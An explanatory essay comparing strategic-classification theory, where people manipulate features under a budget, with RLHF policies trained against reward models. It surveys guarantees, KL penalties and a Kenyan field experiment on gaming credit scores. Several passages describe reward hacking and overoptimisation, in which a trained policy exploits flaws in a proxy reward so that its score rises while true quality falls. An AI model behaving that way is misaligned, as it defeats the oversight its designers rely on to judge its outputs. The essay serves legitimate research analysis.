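# Strategic people with manipulation budgets versus policies trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model

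## What are the two kinds of optimiser?

Strategic classification is a branch of machine-learning theory that studies decision rules for people who can change their features, with some effort or expense, after learning the rule. For example, if a bank publishes how it scores loan applications, applicants will adjust what they put on the form, so the bank has to choose its rule with that in mind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of turning a raw language model into a usable assistant. Developers train a second network to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model until its answers score highly on that network. Both settings involve optimising against an imperfect measure, and writers in both fields cite Goodhart's law. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives the law in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure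 becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The optimiser in strategic classification is a person with limited money and patience, while in RLHF it is a training algorithm that can try again a hundred thousand times. Theorists have proved a good deal about how well a decision rule can hold up against such a person, but it is much less clear how useful those proofs are when the optimiser is a training algorithm.

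### An applicant facing a published rule

The founding example is about books. The number of books in a household correlates with a child's success at school, so an admissions office might want to count them, and parents who hear of it can fill an attic with books nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turned this into a game with two players. The designer moves first and publishes a classifier f, which gives each applicant +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). An applicant with features x then reads f and may change those features to x' before the decision. The change has a manipulation cost, written c(x, x'), and the applicant chooses the x' that maximises

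f(x') − c(x, x').

That choice is the applicant's best response. The designer wants the decision to match the applicant's true label, which is whether the applicant deserved acceptance based on the original features x, before acquiring any books. She may have to learn about true labels from a sample of past cases, but Hardt and colleagues assume throughout that she knows the cost function.

Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 on this scale, so nobody pays 2 or more for it. This ceiling is the manipulation budget. Suppose the school accepts households with 100 books and each extra book costs 0.05. A family with 70 books pays 1.5 and gets in. A family with 50 would have to pay 2.5, so it buys none. No family buys 40 or more books, and the theory's guarantees come from the designer knowing this limit and planning around it.

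Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, write the value of acceptance as γ. The applicant maximises γf(x') − c(x, x'), where f is 0 or 1, so the budget is γ. Jagadeesan and colleagues doubt that real people respond as precisely as this formula requires. Their alternative model relaxes the other assumptions but keeps the budget, so applicants misjudge the rule but none makes a change whose cost c exceeds γ.

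The budget also limits how far an applicant can raise a score. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies a rule that scores applicants by a weighted sum of their features. Changing feature i by one unit adds wᵢ to the score and uses αᵢ of the budget. An applicant therefore puts all the effort into the feature with the highest ratio wᵢ/αᵢ, and a budget of γ can raise the score by at most γ times that ratio.

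### A policy trained against a reward model

RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have already trained to imitate good answers written by people. Three stages follow.

The first is collecting preference pairs. People see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. In a real example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered Jacob Zuma, while the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. Much of the method's appeal is that comparing answers is easier than writing a perfect one from scratch.

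Next, developers fit a reward model, a network that gives any output y to a prompt q a score r(q, y). They link scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂, given q) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(q, y₂) − r(q, y₁))).

If two outputs have equal scores, the model predicts that people will prefer each one half the time. A lead of 1 raises that to 73% for the higher-scoring output, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Fitting adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change none of them, and a score of zero has no meaning by itself.

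Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, split their labellers into groups and trained reward models on all but one group at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices in the groups they were trained on and 69.6% in the group left out. This accuracy is respectable, since the labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but most of the comparisons used outputs from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

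The score is the proxy reward. The true reward is how good the output is by the designer's standard, and nobody can compute it. To approximate it, experimenters use a gold reward, the score from a larger reward model that stands in for the human judge. For example, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and trained proxy models with 70 and 160 million parameters on its labels.

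In the last stage developers train the language model itself. In this role it goes by the name of policy, written π: a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Training draws a batch of prompts, samples outputs from the policy, scores each one with the reward model (one scoring is one query), makes the outputs that scored well more probable, and repeats. The objective, averaged over prompts, is to maximise

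average of r(q, y) over outputs y from π − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here π₀ is the base policy, the model before reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it. Each output the trained policy produces has a log ratio, the natural logarithm of its probability under π divided by its probability under π₀. The divergence is the average of these log ratios, measured in nats. If the base policy gave some answer one time in a thousand and the trained policy gives it every time, the divergence on that prompt is 6.9 nats. The coefficient β is the amount subtracted from the objective for each nat, and the whole term is the KL penalty. A designer can also impose a KL limit, which caps the total divergence at K.

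The penalty is there because reward models become unreliable on outputs unlike those they were trained on. As the policy changes, it produces such out-of-distribution outputs, and Wolf and colleagues point out that the reward model still has to score them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual course. Early in training, a higher score goes with real quality, but later, in regions the training data barely covered, superficial traits come to dominate the score. Overoptimisation means that proxy reward keeps rising while true or gold reward falls.

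### The two objectives side by side

Lv and colleagues write the applicant's problem with an explicit weight λ on the cost, which brings the likeness out:

Applicant: maximise f(x') − λ × c(x, x')

Policy: maximise average r(q, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Both optimisers maximise a score minus a weighted distance from a starting point. The original features x correspond to the base policy, the altered features x' to the trained policy, manipulation cost to KL divergence, and the weight λ to β.

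The two optimisers are less alike in how much they can gain. A classifier has two verdicts, so an applicant can gain at most 2 and will never make a change that costs more than 2/λ. Bradley–Terry scores have no upper bound, so the penalty on a policy doesn't set a fixed budget, and how far training moves the policy depends on how much extra score is available.

| | Applicant | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
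| Who sets the cost | The applicant's circumstances; the designer has to estimate it | The designer, who chooses β and may choose zero |
| What the cost binds | Each applicant separately | An average over prompts and outputs |
| Queries | None needed: the applicant reads the rule and applies once | Roughly 111,000 and 256,000 in two published runs |
| Feedback | One decision, accept or reject | A numerical score for every output |
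| Experience across cases | Separate: each applicant responds alone | Pooled: all prompts share the same weights |

Designers are free to choose β, and published values vary widely. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. A team at Anthropic used 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) and said the penalty term "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001. These penalties are weighed against scores from different reward models, so a 200-fold range in β need not mean a 200-fold range in strictness, but the designers set each value by their own judgement alone. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent teams omit the penalty altogether. A bank, by contrast, cannot choose how difficult or expensive it is for an applicant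 to inflate a reported income.

Averaging divergence over prompts lets a policy move far from the base policy on a few of them. If a policy always gives an answer that the base policy gives one time in a thousand, but does so on only one prompt in a hundred and matches the base policy on the rest, its average divergence is only 0.07 nats. An applicant can't use the budget that other applicants leave unused.

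The query counts come from two runs. Ouyang and colleagues trained on 256,000 outputs, sampled in response to about 31,000 distinct prompts. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, used 768 prompts per round with five outputs each, and its developers released the version from iteration 29. If an iteration is one round, the reward model had scored about 111,000 outputs by then. The developers ran this stage last because a learned reward is especially easy to exploit, and they wanted to optimise against it for as short a time as possible.

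The theory already assumes that the applicant knows the rule perfectly from the start, and many thousands of queries can at best bring a policy close to that knowledge. So a guarantee that holds against a fully informed applicant does not fail just because a policy gets many tries. However, the scores can help a policy improve gradually, because training can favour an output that scores slightly higher than similar ones, whereas an applicant who falls just short of the threshold gets nothing for coming close.

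The subtlest difference is pooling, which Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated in *Wrong the Same Way* with a small network that learned single-digit multiplication on 64 prompts. Instead of a reward model, an automatic checker accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer for each prompt. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When each prompt had a different wrong answer, training cut that share to 2.5%. The checker rejected each wrong answer on the other 63 prompts, and this made the network less likely to give it on any prompt. When all 64 prompts had the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0% after training but varied widely between runs. When each prompt had its own parameters, the share no longer depended on how many prompts had the same wrong answer. So pooling can suppress an exploit as well as spread it, and a theory in which each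 applicant responds alone includes neither effect.

### Where the comparison is loose

An applicant already has features x before the designer sets the rule. In the basic model, those original features determine the true label, and changing them afterwards does not change the label. Buying books, for example, does not make the child a better student. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) describes changing features to win acceptance without altering the target label as gaming. The designer therefore tries to classify applicants by their true labels despite any changes they make.

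Later work in the field drops that restriction. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) describe a software company that favours job applicants with open-source contributions. Applicants who respond by contributing more will improve if contributing makes people better engineers, but they are gaming the rule if good engineers merely happen to contribute more. The two cases can look identical in the data, and Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that rewards improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what.

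The designer trains a policy to improve its outputs, so she cares about the quality of the new output and has no interest in recovering what the base policy would have written. The new output is often better. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred outputs from models trained with reinforcement learning to outputs from models that had only learned to imitate demonstrations. In *Rufus-Air*, the stage that used a learned reward raised the model's win rate on a separate benchmark from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Distance from the base policy is therefore a poor measure of harm, and a penalty that stopped all movement would also prevent these improvements.

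The two settings also differ in who the players are. A bank and its applicants are separate parties with separate interests, whereas in RLHF a single developer builds the reward model, runs the optimiser and sets the penalty for moving away from the base policy. The policy need not have interests of its own. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026), which borrows its model from the economics of employment contracts, assumes only that a system behaves as if it maximised some objective. The system has a budget of effort to divide among aspects of quality, some of which the evaluation covers and some of which it misses. This budget does not limit how far the outputs may move from those of the base policy.

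### The claim and the reply

We test the claim that guarantees proved for agents with manipulation budgets largely fail for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Those guarantees depend on a limit to how far each agent will move, which exists even if the designer does nothing. A policy in training has no such limit unless someone adds one, and designers usually add a penalty on how far the policy moves on average.

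The best reply is that a KL penalty is a manipulation cost, since it occupies the same place in the objective. The developer also knows its coefficient β exactly, whereas a bank can only guess at its applicants' costs. On that view, the theory should suit RLHF better than it suits lending. The dispute is about what a nat measures, and in particular whether outputs that seriously reduce the true reward can lie only a few nats from the base policy and so incur little penalty.

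## What does a manipulation budget let a designer guarantee?

Theorists mostly use a manipulation cost to work out how far each applicant can move, so that the designer can allow for that movement when she sets her rule. Whether a KL penalty can replace the cost depends on that use.

### The game and its benchmark

Hardt and colleagues call the designer Jury and the applicant Contestant, and they define two versions of the game. In the full-information version, both players know the cost function, the distribution of applicants and each applicant's true label. Jury's payoff is the share of applicants whose final verdict matches their true label. The strategic maximum is the highest payoff Jury can get from any classifier when applicants respond optimally.

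In the second version, which is closer to a real admissions office, Jury knows only the cost function and a sample of past applicants, with their unaltered features and true labels. Hardt and colleagues call a learning method strategy-robust if, with high probability over the sample, it produces a rule whose payoff is within a small error ε of the strategic maximum.

This guarantee is relative to the strategic maximum, so it can hold even when accuracy is low. A strategy-robust method gets close to 95% if the maximum is 95%, but only close to a coin toss if manipulation is so easy that no rule can beat one.

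### Scores from 0 to 100

Suppose an exam gives scores from 0 to 100, applicants with a true score of at least 60 are qualified, and acceptance is worth 1 to everyone. The manipulation budget is then 1. Suppose also that an applicant who would exactly break even makes the move. (Hardt and colleagues assume that such an applicant stays put, which matters only at the boundary.)

If applicants have a manipulation budget of 1 and raising a score by one point uses 0.5 of it, they can add at most 2 points. A cut-off of 60 would then admit everyone whose original score is at least 58. Setting the cut-off at 62 lets the designer admit exactly those whose original score is at least 60. An applicant at 60 can reach 62 by using the whole budget, but an applicant at 59 would need 1.5 and doesn't try.

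If raising a score by one point takes 0.05 of the value of acceptance, applicants can add up to 20 points. A cut-off of 80 then sorts them as accurately as before, even though manipulation is ten times easier. However, a qualified applicant with a true score of 60 has to spend as much as acceptance is worth to get in.

At 0.02 a point, applicants can raise their scores by up to 50 points. The designer needs a cut-off of 110, but the maximum score is 100. If she sets the cut-off at 100, everyone with a true score of 50 or more passes. When all true scores are equally common, this wrongly admits the tenth of applicants whose true scores are between 50 and 60, and no other rule does better. At 0.01 a point, anyone can reach any score, so every cut-off admits everyone. Her best option is then to reject all applicants, which is the correct decision for 60% of them.

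The cut-off she needs is 60 plus 1 divided by the cost per point, and it stays on the scale as long as a point costs at least 0.025. A designer can therefore tolerate a low cost if she knows it and the scale extends far enough above the true standard. She also needs the cost to be the same for everyone. If some applicants can raise their scores by 2 points and others by 20, a cut-off of 62 admits some applicants with a true score of 42, while a cut-off of 80 rejects some with a true score of 70.

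### Which costs make a good rule easy to find?

The exam has only one feature. Hardt and colleagues' main theorem extends the raised cut-off to any number of features, on condition that the cost is separable, meaning that it has the form

c(x, x') = max(0, c₂(x') − c₁(x)).

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which assigns a price to each set of features. An applicant who moves to more expensive features pays the difference, and one who moves to cheaper features pays nothing. Buying books works like this, and so does spam if the price of a message reflects how much the spammer would lose by sending it instead of a more lucrative one. For example, removing a link to malware makes the message less useful to the spammer.

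Separable costs simplify the problem because only one accepted point matters. With a budget of 2, an applicant gets in if some accepted x' costs less than 2 to reach, and the easiest one to reach is always the one with the lowest c₂. Two rules with the same lowest accepted c₂ therefore admit the same people, even if the rules differ elsewhere. The designer loses nothing by using a cut-off on c₂, so she has only one number to choose. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm tries the cut-offs suggested by the sample, counts how many sampled applicants each would misclassify after they move, and keeps the one with the fewest errors.

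The algorithm is fast even if the true labels follow a pattern too complicated for any efficient method to learn. By the formula in the theorem, about 400,000 labelled cases are always enough to come within 10 percentage points of the strategic maximum with 95% confidence. However, the resulting rule depends only on the price of an applicant's features. If qualified and unqualified applicants start with equally expensive features, no rule can separate them.

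Many natural costs are not separable. A metric is a cost that behaves like a distance, in that it is the same in both directions and a detour never costs less than the direct route. Hardt and colleagues proved that for metrics, computing the strategic maximum accurately is NP-hard, even for a designer who knows every true label. A fast general method would also solve a large class of other problems that have no known fast method. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a population in which every move costs either 1.5 or 2.5, just inside or just outside the budget. The error the theorem allows shrinks as the population grows, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast method that always comes within, say, 5 percentage points of the maximum.

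If the applicant's cost is the minimum of k separable costs, a version of the algorithm still works, but its running time grows exponentially with k. Any cost on a finite population can be written this way with a large enough k, but the k required for the metric in the hardness proof grows in proportion to the size of the population.

A designer might settle for a rule that she cannot improve by changing any single verdict. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding such a rule is also hard in general. The problem is PLS-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a family of local-search problems that researchers believe have no fast solution.

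These results limit how quickly a designer can find a good rule, but a good rule may still exist, unlike in the exam when a point costs 0.02. In practice, approximate methods do well when they have the right cost function. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) describes an experiment on spam data. A classifier that ignored manipulation was 81% accurate on unaltered messages but about 54% accurate once spammers could respond, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A method that anticipated the responses using the correct cost function brought accuracy back to about 80% over a wide range of costs.

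### A safety margin for linear scores

Many rules compare a weighted sum of an applicant's features with a cut-off. The limit on how far a budget can raise such a sum has a general form. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, assume that the cost of a change depends on its length. Let u be the greatest length that the budget pays for. With weights w, strategic movement then changes an applicant's score by at most

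u × ‖w‖*.

The second factor is the dual norm of the weights, which is the largest rise in score that a change of length 1 can produce. Its value depends on how length is measured. For two features with weights 3 and 4, it is 5 if length is Euclidean and 4 if length is the sum of the absolute changes in the features.

- If length is ordinary straight-line distance, the best change of length 1 raises the first feature by 0.6 and the second by 0.8. The score rises by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.
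- If length is the sum of the changes, the applicant puts everything into the second feature and gains 4.
- If length is the largest single change, the applicant can raise both features by 1 and gains 7.

An applicant whose budget allows a change of length 2 gains at most 10, 8 or 14 points respectively. The dual norm is large when the score is sensitive to features that are easy to change, so a designer can also reduce the effect of manipulation by giving those features less weight.

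Because the gain from manipulation has a known maximum, the designer can add it to the cut-off as a safety margin. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives this margin as 2‖w‖*/c when manipulation costs c per unit of length and the budget is 2. The designer starts with a rule that would classify everyone correctly if nobody moved, then raises its cut-off by the margin. Applicants below the old cut-off cannot reach the new one, those between the two move up to the new cut-off and pass, and those above the new cut-off have no reason to move, so everyone is classified correctly.

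Shen and colleagues set no upper limit on features, so their applicants never reach the top of a scale as they do in the exam. Shen and colleagues also want applicants to have no reason to manipulate. Applicants have no reason to when no qualified applicant's true score lies between the old and new cut-offs, so the researchers look for the rule that leaves the widest gap between the qualified and the unqualified.

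A reward model is a neural network, so its score is not a weighted sum of features. The gain from a change of length 1 therefore depends on the starting point. To bound that gain, the designer would need a limit on how steeply the score rises anywhere within reach. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) explains that much of the field uses linear rules because a formula directly gives the applicant's best response, and that there has been little progress on non-linear models.

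Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* that a limit on movement is not enough to keep learning possible for every shape of rule. They measure the complexity of a family of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. A designer can learn a good rule from examples, in the standard sense, exactly when this number is finite.

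The counterexample uses the whole numbers from 1 to n on a line. Each subset S of these numbers has a rule that accepts one point just above each member of S, at a distance unique to that subset. No two rules accept the same point, so the VC dimension is 1. If everyone can move by up to 1/3, an applicant who starts 1/3 above the number i can reach an accepted point exactly when i belongs to S. For any combination of these n applicants, some rule therefore admits exactly that combination, and the VC dimension rises to n. A fuller version of the construction makes it infinite for any limit on movement, however small.

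Filmus and colleagues also found that learning remains possible if the designer can describe both the rules and the limits on movement with arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. This condition covers common neural network designs and limits based on KL divergence, so at least formally it covers the components of RLHF. But learning here means getting close to the best rule in the family, and in the exam at 0.01 a point, the best rule rejects everyone.

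### Agents with only a few alternatives

Some manipulations are choices from a short list, such as opening another credit card or retaking a test. Theorists describe these with a manipulation graph, in which each point is a possible set of features and a link from x to x' means that an agent with features x can switch to x'. The maximum degree, Δ, is the largest number of alternatives open to any agent. A budget and a cost function determine such a graph, since the links are the moves that the budget covers.

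In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) use these graphs to count mistakes when agents arrive one at a time. The designer publishes a rule, the agent responds, and the designer then sees the agent's altered features and true label. She can change her rule before the next agent arrives. She has a list H of |H| candidate rules, at least one of which would make no mistakes. An adversary may choose which agents arrive.

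If agents could not manipulate, the designer could follow the majority of the candidate rules that have made no mistake so far. Each error would eliminate at least half of them, so with 1,000 candidates she would make at most 9 mistakes. With manipulation, this method can keep making mistakes forever. Suppose a central point is linked to Δ outer points, and each outer point has one candidate rule that accepts only that point. No point has majority support, so the designer rejects everything. A deserving agent at the centre gains nothing by moving and is wrongly rejected. Every candidate rule would have admitted this agent, who could have moved to the point that rule accepts, so the designer eliminates none of the rules and the same thing happens with the next agent.

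Ahmadi and colleagues' remedy is to accept a point as soon as a share of 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining candidates accepts it. Each mistake then eliminates at least that share, and the total number of mistakes is at most

(Δ + 2) × ln |H|.

With 10 alternatives and 1,000 candidates, the guarantee comes to 82 mistakes. There is also a proof that no deterministic method can ensure fewer than Δ − 1 mistakes on every graph. If even the best candidate makes mistakes, an adversary can force a deterministic designer to make Δ times as many.

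Much of this damage comes from having to publish a rule before seeing the agent's features. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) gives bounds in terms of d, the number of mistakes an adversary could force if nobody manipulated. A designer who sees each agent's original features before picking her rule makes on the order of d × log Δ mistakes. A designer who picks her rule first and uses a deterministic method can make at least d × (Δ − 1) mistakes, even if she sees the original features afterwards. When Δ, the number of alternatives, is 1,000, the factors multiplying d are roughly 7 and 1,000.

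Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, asked whether a designer can do better by choosing her rule at random each time and showing it to the agent. Their designer occasionally accepts everybody. Nobody then has a reason to move, so she sees true features, but she also admits some agents who don't deserve it. Over T agents, the expected number of mistakes is at most on the order of the smaller of √(T × d × log Δ) and d × Δ × log Δ. With d = 1, Δ = 1,000 alternatives and T = 10,000 agents, these are about 260 and 6,900, ignoring constant factors. But the advantage disappears in long runs. They proved that once T exceeds d × Δ², which is a million agents in this example, every method, random or not, must make on the order of d × Δ mistakes on some graphs.

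### An agent that can write any text

Suppose the features are a text of 100 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000¹⁰⁰ such texts, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. If an agent can replace its text with any other, every text has a link to every other, so Δ is also about 10⁴⁷⁰. Ahmadi and colleagues' bound of (Δ + 2) × ln |H| mistakes is then larger than the number of agents there will ever be, so it is useless.

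The bounds that depend on log Δ look better, because the natural logarithm of 10⁴⁷⁰ is only about 1,082. For a million agents and d = 1, Hutton and colleagues' formula gives about 33,000 mistakes, or an error rate of around 3%, again ignoring constants.

This figure applies only if some rule makes no mistakes. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, such a rule must let every deserving agent reach an accepted text and let no undeserving agent reach one. When everyone can write anything, accepting even one text lets everyone in, so a perfect rule can exist only if all agents deserve the same verdict. In that case, by a sharper bound that Ahmadi and colleagues proved for densely linked graphs, the designer makes at most one mistake, after which she knows what everyone deserves. If agents deserve different verdicts, the best rule is to accept everyone or reject everyone, as in the exam at 0.01 a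 point.

A limit on reach changes this even when the number of alternatives stays enormous. An agent that can change only one token still has about 5 million alternatives, so the bound on the designer's mistakes while learning, (Δ + 2) × ln |H|, is still far too large to be of practical use. But she may now be able to find texts that deserving agents can reach with one change and undeserving agents cannot. The limit on reach therefore determines whether there is a good rule for her to learn.

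### What each guarantee requires

| Guarantee | Cost | Reach | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A near-optimal rule, found efficiently (Hardt and colleagues) | Separable and the same for everyone | Any move that costs less than 2 | The cost function, and true labels for a sample of unaltered features |
| A raised cut-off that sorts correctly (Shen and colleagues) | Proportional to the length of the change | A length of at most 2/c, with no ceiling on the features | The price c, how to measure length, and a linear rule that is correct for unaltered features |
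| Learning from examples remains possible (Filmus and colleagues) | Any cost whose limits on movement she can describe with arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms | A fixed set of alternatives for each starting point | Which alternatives each applicant has, and enough labelled examples |
| At most (Δ + 2) × ln \|H\| mistakes (Ahmadi and colleagues) | Within the budget for linked features and above it for all others | At most Δ alternatives | The graph, the true label after each decision, and a list of rules that includes a perfect one |

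## How well can the cost be known, and what if the estimate is wrong?

The guarantees so far require the designer to know what manipulation costs, or at least how far each applicant can move. A bank does not start out knowing this. One way to learn it is to pay people to manipulate and watch how they respond, as three researchers did with smartphone users in Kenya.

### Paying people to change how they use their phones

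Some lending apps in Kenya score applicants by how they use their phones, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limits. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) built an app to imitate these products and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of each person's phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to characteristics that the app predicted from phone use, such as income or performance on an intelligence test.

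The experiment had three kinds of week. In control weeks, participants earned the same amount however they used their phones, so the researchers could observe their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid for a single behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random, and some rates were negative, so participants lost money for each call. In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone whose phone use resembled, for example, a high earner's.

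The weeks that paid for one behaviour reveal its cost. The researchers assumed that moving a behaviour k units away from its natural level costs ½ck², so each extra unit costs more than the one before. Someone who earns b for each unit keeps going until the next unit would cost more than b, which happens at

k = b/c.

The estimate of c (in cents) was 0.035 for sending texts, so a payment of one cent per text should produce about 29 extra texts a week. For making calls it was 0.48, which gives about two extra calls, and for receiving calls it was 1.11, which gives about one. These estimates make sense, since texts are cheaper than calls and it is easier to call someone than to get someone to call you.

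Because these payments rise with every unit, no single prize sets a manipulation budget. People stop manipulating because the cost rises, and they go further when the rule sets a higher payment per unit.

The online appendix, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), lists cost estimates for 64 behaviours. Some are enormous, such as more than 3 million for lengthening the average call by one second, which in practice means that payments hardly changed the behaviour. The researchers couldn't afford to estimate costs for all of the 1,000 or so features. They also worried that people would find easier methods over time. According to an earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), they used focus groups to find the most effective ways to change each feature, then discussed such methods with participants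 when they joined.

Costs differed between people as well as between behaviours. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found manipulation about twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Self-reported technical skill accounted for a difference of only 9%, so the designer could not predict most of this variation. The variation matters because a designer can easily correct for manipulation that is the same for everyone. If everybody adds 20 texts, she subtracts a constant, just as she raises the cut-off in the exam. But the number of texts becomes a worse guide to who people are if some add 20 and others add 40.

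### How the robust rule performed

The researchers compared two ways of choosing a rule. The first was LASSO, a standard method that fits a weighted sum to past data and drops features with little predictive value. It assumed that people would keep behaving as they did in control weeks. The second, robust method used the cost estimates to predict how people would respond to each possible set of weights, then chose the weights that would predict best after that response. The researchers limited each rule to at most three features so that it would be easy to read on a small phone.

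For income, the ordinary rule paid 0.625 cents per outgoing call and 0.065 per incoming text, and deducted 0.395 per outgoing text. The robust rule kept most of the payment for calls, at 0.542 cents, but cut the deduction for outgoing texts to 0.107. It also replaced incoming texts with texts sent or received in the evening, which are somewhat harder to manipulate.

Participants then faced one of the rules. Some saw the formula and could use a calculator to work out their earnings, while others knew only which characteristic the app was looking for. The table gives the root mean squared error across all the characteristics in the study. This measures the typical gap between what people received and what they should have received.

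| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, with no reason to manipulate | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Forecast for a published rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Actual result, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual result, rule published | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When participants could see the rule, the robust method reduced the error by 11%, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the improvement was 19 cents, which could easily be due to chance. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence test scores.

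The forecasts directly test the cost estimates. The forecast was 11 cents too low for the robust rule but more than $3 too high for the ordinary rule, which people exploited much less than the estimated costs implied. So the estimates were good enough to find a better rule, but they didn't reliably predict how people would respond to an arbitrary one.

Even fairly poor cost estimates can help. In a simulation with three features by Björkegren and colleagues, a designer used estimates that were double the true costs and ignored how the features interact. Her average squared error was 10.8, compared with 1.9 for a designer with the right costs and 3,961 for one who ignored manipulation.

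The researchers also asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. The guesses barely distinguished easy behaviours from hard ones. Among seven behaviours compared in the appendix, the highest cost implied by the guesses was about 1.5 times the lowest, whereas the ratio estimated from the experiment was about 100. In simulations, a rule built on the guesses still achieved about four-fifths of the possible improvement for income, but none for intelligence.

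### When people do not know the rule

Across all the rules in the experiment, participants moved in the rewarded direction 75% of the time when they could see the formula and 39% of the time when they could not. The ordinary income rule, for example, rewarded people for making more calls and sending fewer texts. Participants who could not see it made slightly fewer calls and sent slightly more texts on average, although neither change was distinguishable from zero. Publishing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. If the designer switched to the robust rule at the same time, error would rise by only 9%.

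How much uncertainty deters people from manipulating depends on their attitude to risk. Björkegren and colleagues point out that someone who cares only about average earnings responds to the weights they expect, so uncertainty about the weights doesn't change their behavior. A person who dislikes risk manipulates less, because the effort may bring no reward. The designer could exploit this by keeping her rule vague, but then honest applicants wouldn't know how she was judging them either.

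Secrecy also fails against someone who is willing to experiment. Björkegren and colleagues recount a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied a phone lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He worked out the lender's algorithm and took $30,000 in one day. Most applicants would never run such an experiment, but a policy in training receives thousands of scores from its reward model.

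### AI is changing what manipulation costs

An applicant can now ask a language model what to do. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) simulated 1,000 applicants in each of five settings, including hiring, loans and law school admissions. In one version, the applicants knew how the score would change with each feature and used a standard formula to find their best response, weighing the gain against a cost that rose with the square of their effort. In the other, they took advice from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, none of which had access to the decision rule.

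The advice raised scores by about as much as the formula in most settings, and GPT-5 raised them more in two of the five. A higher score is not necessarily a better response, since the applicant may have spent more effort to get it. The language models also spread effort more evenly across features and varied their advice more from person to person. A designer who uses the standard formula may therefore still predict the average response fairly well, even if she gets individuals wrong. But she can rely less on secrecy if applicants can get good advice about a rule that neither they nor their adviser has seen. Xie and colleagues chose the cost of changing each feature, so their simulation does not measure whether AI lowers that cost.

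*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) studies how an employer should screen applicants when it cannot observe their ability to manipulate. The employer sees each applicant's credentials and work history, and can also ask for a report, such as a cover letter or a take-home task, as evidence of qualities that credentials don't show. Applicants can exaggerate in these reports, at a cost that depends on the size of the exaggeration divided by θ, the applicant's manipulation ability.

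Suppose the cost is the square of the ratio of the exaggeration to θ, and a job is worth 1. Then nobody will exaggerate by more than θ. If θ is never more than 5, an applicant who reports 80 must have a true quality of at least 75. If AI helps some applicants much more than others, so that θ ranges from 0 to 50, an applicant who reports 80 could have a true quality as low as 30. An applicant with a quality of 75 and a θ of 5 then looks the same as one with a quality of 40 and a θ of 40.

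Qian and Yu prove that as manipulation ability becomes more spread out, the benefit of using applicants' reports shrinks towards zero. They measure this benefit as the value of good hires minus what applicants spend on exaggeration, and their result covers every possible hiring rule, including lotteries. The best rule eventually chooses almost the same people as one that looks only at credentials and work history. They call this strategic feature collapse. The result depends on the assumption that manipulation ability is unrelated to true quality among applicants with the same credentials, though they acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker applicants most.

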